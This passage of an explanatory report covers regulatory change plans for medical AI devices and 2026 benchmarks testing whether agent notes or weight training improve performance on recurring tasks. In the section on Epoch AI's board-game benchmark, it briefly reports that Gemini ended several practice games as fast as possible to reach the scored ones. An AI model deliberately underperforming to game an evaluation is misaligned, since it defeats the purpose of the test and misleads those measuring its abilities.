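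The Act doesn't say how detailed that description must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The EU's separate Medical Device Regulation has no exact equivalent of a substantial modification, so a maker could satisfy the AI Act's exception and still need a new assessment under the device rules. The cost of such assessments often leads makers to sell a model that never changes, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains. The reform would add change plans to the device rules, but again only for changes the maker can foresee when applying.

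The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is meant for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

### Prompts, documents and memory

Section 515C applies to changes to a device, not just to its model's weights, so a plan could in principle cover an edited prompt or a new document. But most of the FDA's advice concerns models that the maker retrains.

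Updates to a device's documents could fit fairly well into a plan approved in advance. For a device that answers doctors' questions from a collection of treatment guidelines, the plan could name the medical societies whose guidelines the maker may add, the staff who must approve each one, and a set of questions that the updated device must answer correctly. Nobody can know what the next guideline will recommend, but the FDA accepts retraining on new scans, whose contents are also unknown in advance. Unlike new scans, a new guideline can change the right answers, so somebody has to keep the test up to date as well. A guideline on another disease could also take the device beyond its authorised use.

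Prompts are easy to test and to restore to an earlier version, but it is hard to tell which edits matter. If a change couldn't significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker of a medical device only has to record it and doesn't need a plan or a new application. The length limits in Claude Code's system prompt might have seemed like such a change until wider tests showed that they did harm. A device maker would be safer running the full set of tests after every prompt edit.

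Memory is the hardest to fit into a plan. The FDA will consider automatic updates and changes that differ between hospitals or patients, and suggests that makers set clear limits on them. But if a device writes its own notes at each hospital, its copies soon differ and the maker has no single version to test. The maker could test the note-taking procedure on simulated patient histories, but this wouldn't reveal a false note that the device had already written at one hospital. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give general permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

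The limit on replacing models would affect a maker that builds its device on another company's language model. The supplier might withdraw that model or change how it behaves, and the maker couldn't have described the replacement in its plan. A contract that keeps the tested version available would give the maker time to test the replacement and, if necessary, apply for approval again.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee can advise the agency but can't set rules. At a meeting on November 20 and 21, 2024, it discussed generative devices, which produce new text or images. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a set of slides by an FDA official dated November 21, presents change plans and monitoring after release as ways to manage AI devices in general. The committee discussed generative devices for mental health in November 2025.

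The six example devices in the FDA's 2024 guidance include software for skin lesions, ventilator settings and feeding tubes, but no chatbot. A chatbot maker would have to work out with the FDA which changes a plan could cover, and the agency encourages makers to start that discussion before they apply.

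## Does stored experience make an agent better? Tests on tasks that return

One way to test whether an agent's own notes help it is to run the agent with its notes and again with the notes wiped. Several groups ran tests like this in 2026. Developers disagree about whether an agent can learn from experience through text alone or whether someone has to change its weights, and the results bear on that question.

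### Text or weights

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, argues for storing what an agent learns as text rather than training it into the model. People can read, check and delete notes, and restore an earlier version if an edit makes the agent worse. They can also move the notes to a new model, whereas anything trained into the old model doesn't carry over. If developers train on users' conversations, they must also decide whose conversations to use and how to keep one customer's private information from reaching another.

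Letta adds that models are too large for developers to keep a copy of the weights for every update. This point is weaker, because low-rank adapters store the trained changes in a small separate file. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained on, and it isn't human-readable.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes agent memory as the fast half of learning and argues that agents still lack the slow half, in which training turns experience into lasting knowledge. The paper concedes that such training would still cause some forgetting, and that nobody yet knows how to check whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its examples. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram want to put a team's knowledge directly into the weights, giving the model as much knowledge of a company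 as an employee has after several years.

Hardly anyone wants agents to rely only on notes or only on training. Letta expects agents to distil their notes into weights eventually, mainly because long contexts are expensive. Dorovatas and colleagues want occasional training because they expect it to produce general skill that stored records don't. If they are right, notes should help most when a familiar kind of task comes back, and training should also help with new kinds.

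### How Continual-ARC works

In November 2026, Lenton and colleagues published Continual-ARC, a benchmark that tests both. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. The agent sees an input grid and has to produce the output. Whenever a rule comes back, software generates a new grid, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer.

The main version has 200 puzzles built from 25 rules, each used eight times. A rule comes up a few times, disappears and returns later. The typical gap between appearances of a rule is five puzzles, and the longest is 141. Each puzzle has a label that identifies its rule. Each also starts a new conversation, so the agent carries over only what it saved.

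The agent has a budget of 16 points for each puzzle. It uses one point for each wrong answer and one for each demonstration, which is a worked example of the rule, up to eight of each. After an answer, it learns only whether the answer was right. A puzzle that it never solves counts as the full 16 points. If it requests three demonstrations, gives one wrong answer and then solves the puzzle, it has used 4 points, or 25% of the budget.

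The *share learned* compares three averages over the 200 puzzles:

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

*U* is the share of the budget that the agent used. *U*₀ is what the same agent used with its memory wiped before every puzzle, which is the reset baseline. *U** is what it would have used with perfect memory, paying the reset agent's price the first time it met each rule and nothing after that. If the reset agent used 40% of the budget, the agent with memory 31%, and perfect memory would have used 10%, then

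L = (40 − 31) / (40 − 10) = 0.3

and the agent made 30% of the savings that memory could have given it. A negative value means that the memory did harm. A strong model gets no credit for solving puzzles cheaply if it does so just as cheaply with an empty memory.

After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze each agent and gave it two tests, one with 100 new grids for the 25 rules it had already encountered and one with 100 puzzles whose rules were new to it. They measured how much less of the budget each agent used with its memory than with its memory wiped, as a percentage. For example, one agent used 4.6% of the budget on the familiar rules, compared with 17.7% when wiped, which is 74% less.

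### Rules the agents had met

The team compared three public scaffolds (prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw) with two much simpler kinds of memory. A *demonstration cache* saves every demonstration the model has bought and shows it again for free. A *program library* has the model write a Python program for each rule, keeps the program if it reproduces all the demonstrations, and runs it first when the rule returns.

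The table gives the savings on new puzzles with familiar rules. The scaffold is prime-agent throughout, and GPT-6 Luna ran at high reasoning effort.

| What the system did | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold as shipped | −1% | 12% | −5% |
| Scaffold, told to save anything useful | 2% | 26% | 42% |
| Scaffold, told to save one checked program per rule | 3% | 74% | 72% |
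| Demonstration cache | 37% | 44% | 51% |
| Program library | 65% | 81% | 73% |

Without modification, the scaffolds saved little or nothing, except for GLM. Its 12% saving was within the noise, but its average over three complete runs was 25%, about half of what the demonstration cache saved. All the scaffolds had instructions saying that rules would return and that points were deducted for feedback.

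A general request to save more helped prime-agent with Luna, but the results for hermes-agent and openclaw (18% and 7%) could have been chance. It worked much better to tell the agent in detail to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. With these instructions, savings were 62% to 74% for GLM in prime-agent and Luna in all three scaffolds. They were only 28% to 35% for Luna at low reasoning effort, and Qwen, a small model with 9 billion weights, had no measurable savings.

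The reset agents received the same detailed instructions, so these savings come from the stored programs and not from better advice on how to play. But the instructions came from people who already knew what kind of memory would work on these puzzles, so the instructions are more like a curated skill than something the agents learned for themselves.

### The right rule on 40 of 154 returns

GLM had written 106 notes by the end of the 200 puzzles without being told how, including a description in words of each of the 25 rules. The problem was retrieving the right note.

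At the start of each puzzle, prime-agent put at most six notes in the model's context, each cut off after a few lines. It chose them without information about which rule the puzzle would use. On 154 occasions, GLM returned to a rule it had a note on, but the selected notes included one on that rule only 40 times.

| | Right note shown (40 returns) | Right note not shown (114 returns) | Memory wiped |
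|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations bought per puzzle | 0.88 | 2.11 | 2.29 |
| Budget used | 10.6% | 23.7% | 24.7% |

When the right note was missing, GLM did barely better than with no memory. It could have searched its notes, but searched or read them on only 43 of the 154 returns. The 40 returns weren't a random sample, so easier rules might explain some of the difference, but the pattern is hard to explain without the notes. A simple fix would be to choose notes after reading the puzzle's label.

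The other failures happened at different points. With Luna, prime-agent never marked a note as global, so it saved nothing that a later session could find. Hermes-agent loaded its skills on nearly every return, but they mostly contained general advice. Openclaw promotes a note to its permanent memory only after recalling it several times through different searches, and no note ever qualified. When told to save more, openclaw wrote dozens of notes named after particular rules but almost never opened them.

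The test setup may explain some of this. Several of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for revising its memory, failed to load because of how Lenton and colleagues had installed the agent. When they replayed some of the puzzles with the skills working, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Lenton's employer also builds agent systems, though none of the three in the test.

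### Rules the agents had never met

The 25 rules came from a collection of 400, all of which draw on the same 160 basic operations, such as filling cells or moving objects. An agent that stored these operations could have reused them on new rules, but no scaffold did this well enough to show a clear gain. GLM in prime-agent as shipped came closest, saving about 8% on unseen rules once the team had pooled many repeated tests.

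The team told GLM to build a library of small reusable functions, and GLM wrote 75. But 21 of its 25 programs each just called a single function that contained the puzzle's whole solution. The team then gave GLM 131 of the real operations, ready to use. GLM used them in fewer than a tenth of the test puzzles and saved nothing.

Training did carry over to new rules. The team trained Qwen to imitate GLM, using a method called DAgger:

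1. Qwen plays a puzzle in prime-agent.
2. At each point Qwen reached, GLM writes the reply it would have given. GLM has a page of playing advice that Qwen doesn't see.
3. Software trains an adapter for Qwen on GLM's replies from all the puzzles so far.
4. Qwen plays later puzzles with the new adapter, and the process repeats.

The examples start from situations Qwen got into itself, so they include ways to recover from its mistakes. After 200 puzzles, the trained Qwen saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unseen ones. It solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 before training. Adding a second user's puzzles, with 25 more rules, raised the saving on unseen rules to 40%.

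Part of that 29% comes from learning to operate the scaffold. Untrained Qwen often wrote replies that contained no readable action, and it solved more unseen puzzles without prime-agent than with it. Outside the scaffold, it used about 73% of the budget on unseen rules. The trained version used 60%, which is roughly 17% less. Untrained Qwen with the page of playing advice used only 9% less than the reset agent. Training therefore taught Qwen something about solving puzzles beyond that advice, but this accounts for less than the full 29%.

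The most direct comparison of text and weights used GLM as the teacher for both. GLM played all 200 puzzles and stored its work in 71 files. The team put all of them, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's prompt. Qwen then saved 64% on familiar rules, about as much as after training, but only 2% on unseen rules, which is within the noise. GLM also wrote Qwen a letter with the lessons it picked as most likely to help on future puzzles, but this didn't help with unseen rules either.

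This supports the view that training can produce general skill that notes don't provide, but the training data and the notes differed greatly in size and content. GLM's replies came to about 21 million tokens, more than 160 times what fits in Qwen's context. They showed GLM working through thousands of decisions, while most of the files recorded only its conclusions. Nobody has shown that giving Qwen a better-chosen set of worked decisions as text would fail in the same way.

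### How far the result reaches

The trained Qwen learned by copying a stronger model. When Lenton and colleagues instead trained it only on whether it solved each puzzle, it stalled after a few early wins. Self-distillation, which also used the stronger model's moves, left it worse than before training. So the experiment doesn't show that an agent can improve its own weights from experience.

Training also wasn't the cheapest way to solve these puzzles. It took 263 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips, worth about $1,180, plus $71 for GLM's replies. GLM with its memory wiped solved about 94% of the unseen puzzles, nearly twice as many as the student model. A company that could use GLM would have little reason to train the student unless it needed the lower running costs.

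The trained model didn't measurably forget older rules, but its training repeatedly went back over all the earlier puzzles. The benchmark doesn't test whether Qwen became worse at anything else, such as writing or arithmetic.

Most of the tests used fairly small models on the easiest of three sets of ARC puzzles. Early results with a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, look similar. On the second set, the program library saved 92% on familiar rules and the detailed instructions saved 66%, but neither produced a measurable gain on unseen rules. Prime-agent, as shipped, saved nothing measurable on familiar rules. Frontier models might choose better what to store. Saved programs also suit puzzles with exact rules better than they suit most office work.

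The third set uses games like those NVIDIA used to test AVO. Kimi solved 25.8% of the levels on its own and 65.8% in prime-agent. It still solved 65.8% when prime-agent's memory was wiped before every level. The entire gain of 40 percentage points therefore came from the rest of the scaffold, which the first two figures alone would not have shown.

### More realistic work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that look more like jobs: fixing code, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying a database, predicting sales and playing poker. Domain experts reviewed each task. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a shop's product reviews and scores higher for using fewer queries. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. Halfway through, the tables change, so some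 of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The measure is again a comparison with the same system without its past:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If the maximum score is 1, a system that scores 0.4 without its history and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15 / 0.6, or 25%. This gain is on a different scale from the share learned in Continual-ARC, because it is measured against a perfect score, which even perfect memory might not reach.

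The best of 12 systems had a gain of 25.4%. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history left in the context and no memory system at all. Sonnet in Claude Code came close, at 23.9%, and Sonnet with a notepad it kept itself reached 18.2%. The same comparison with GPT-5.4 covers more kinds of memory:

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts short facts | 20.2% | $18.30 |
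| Full history in the context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, which compresses long histories | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory. That holds for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 gained as much as plain context at the same price. The full history has an advantage here because each task has only tens of problems. Letta objects to keeping everything because the context eventually fills up, and a test this short provides little evidence about that.

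The researchers also measured gains on the first problem after a change in the task separately from gains on later problems. ACE gained almost nothing on the first problem, so its playbook helped mainly with further problems of the same kind. Agents often kept an early wrong belief even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. On the outbreak studies, no system learned much.

These models date from the first half of 2026. In Anthropic's own runs of the database task, newer Claude models scored much higher with a memory folder than without one, so the 25% figure is probably out of date for that task.

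The sequence of tasks also affects the result. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks with sequences built so that part of an earlier solution is useful later. Good and bad memory designs were hard to tell apart on the ordinary sequences, but the purpose-built ones showed clearer differences in how well agents with each design picked up new lessons. Memory often brought little gain on ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, and sometimes made the agent worse. A company whose jobs have little in common should expect less from memory than a benchmark of related tasks would suggest.

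### Practising a board game

An agent that plays the same game repeatedly should have an easier time, since everything it learns remains relevant. The research group Epoch AI tested this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game. In its benchmark, EBR-bench, a model plays the opening part of the game up to 30 times. It gets the rules, a list of all the cards and a place for notes, and is told that only the last fifth of the games will count.

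Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports no improvement over 30 games for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced human player completed 20 of the 21 objectives, and all three models stayed far below that. The study had no comparison run with the notes wiped, but the game was the same each time, so the lack of improvement is still good evidence that the notes weren't helping.

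The agents wasted much of their practice. Players build a deck before each game, and the strongest deck can score about twice as much as the weakest. The models tried few of the 32 basic deck types, and each used a single type in at least half of its practice games. Gemini ended games 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the games that counted.

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later guide with more specific steps helped more. As with the puzzle scaffolds, the models were better at using good instructions than at writing their own.

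These results are from July, and newer models may play better. In October, Epoch AI reported rapid improvement at another card game, *Slay the Spire*. Frontier models, which could barely beat it a few months earlier, now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. But a higher score doesn't show that a model learned through practice. For that, its later games have to go better than its first. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did somewhat better at *Earthborne Rangers* than models from a year earlier, which Epoch AI found was because their scores started higher.

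### Training a model to use its notes

If models write notes and then fail to use them well, developers could train that skill directly. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes an experiment along these lines. Despite its founders' aim of putting a team's knowledge into the weights, the company left the knowledge in text. (It shares its name with the ENGRAM system for retiring notes.)

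A separate agent first wrote notes on a large collection of files. Engram then used reinforcement learning to train an adapter for a second model, which could read the notes and files but not change them. The reward went up for correct answers and down as the model used more resources to find them. The notes, prompt and software stayed the same throughout. Engram had already optimised the prompt with GEPA, so training had to improve on a fairly strong starting point.

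Engram ran this on the records of an invented law firm, the data of an invented office-supplies business, and its own internal documents. On questions the model hadn't trained on, accuracy was 7 to 20 percentage points higher after training than before, using the same notes. Engram also reports that the trained models did better than frontier models using those notes.

Training cost between 5% and 30% as much as building the notes. Engram says the training pays for itself within days because the trained models are cheaper to run than frontier models of similar accuracy, but the payback time depends on how many questions a customer asks.

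A model that Engram trained once on an early version of the notes still beat the untrained model after 23 million tokens of edits. Memorized contents would soon have gone out of date, so this suggests that the model had learned general habits, such as which notes to open and when to check the original file. However, the training and test questions drew on the same collections, so some of the gain could still come from knowing what was in them. Engram also ran these tests itself and has an interest in promoting the method.

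The approach keeps some of the advantages that Letta claims for text. Staff can still correct a fact by editing a note, without retraining the model. But they can't read or edit the habits that training produced, and if they switch to a new model, they can keep the notes but will have to repeat the training.
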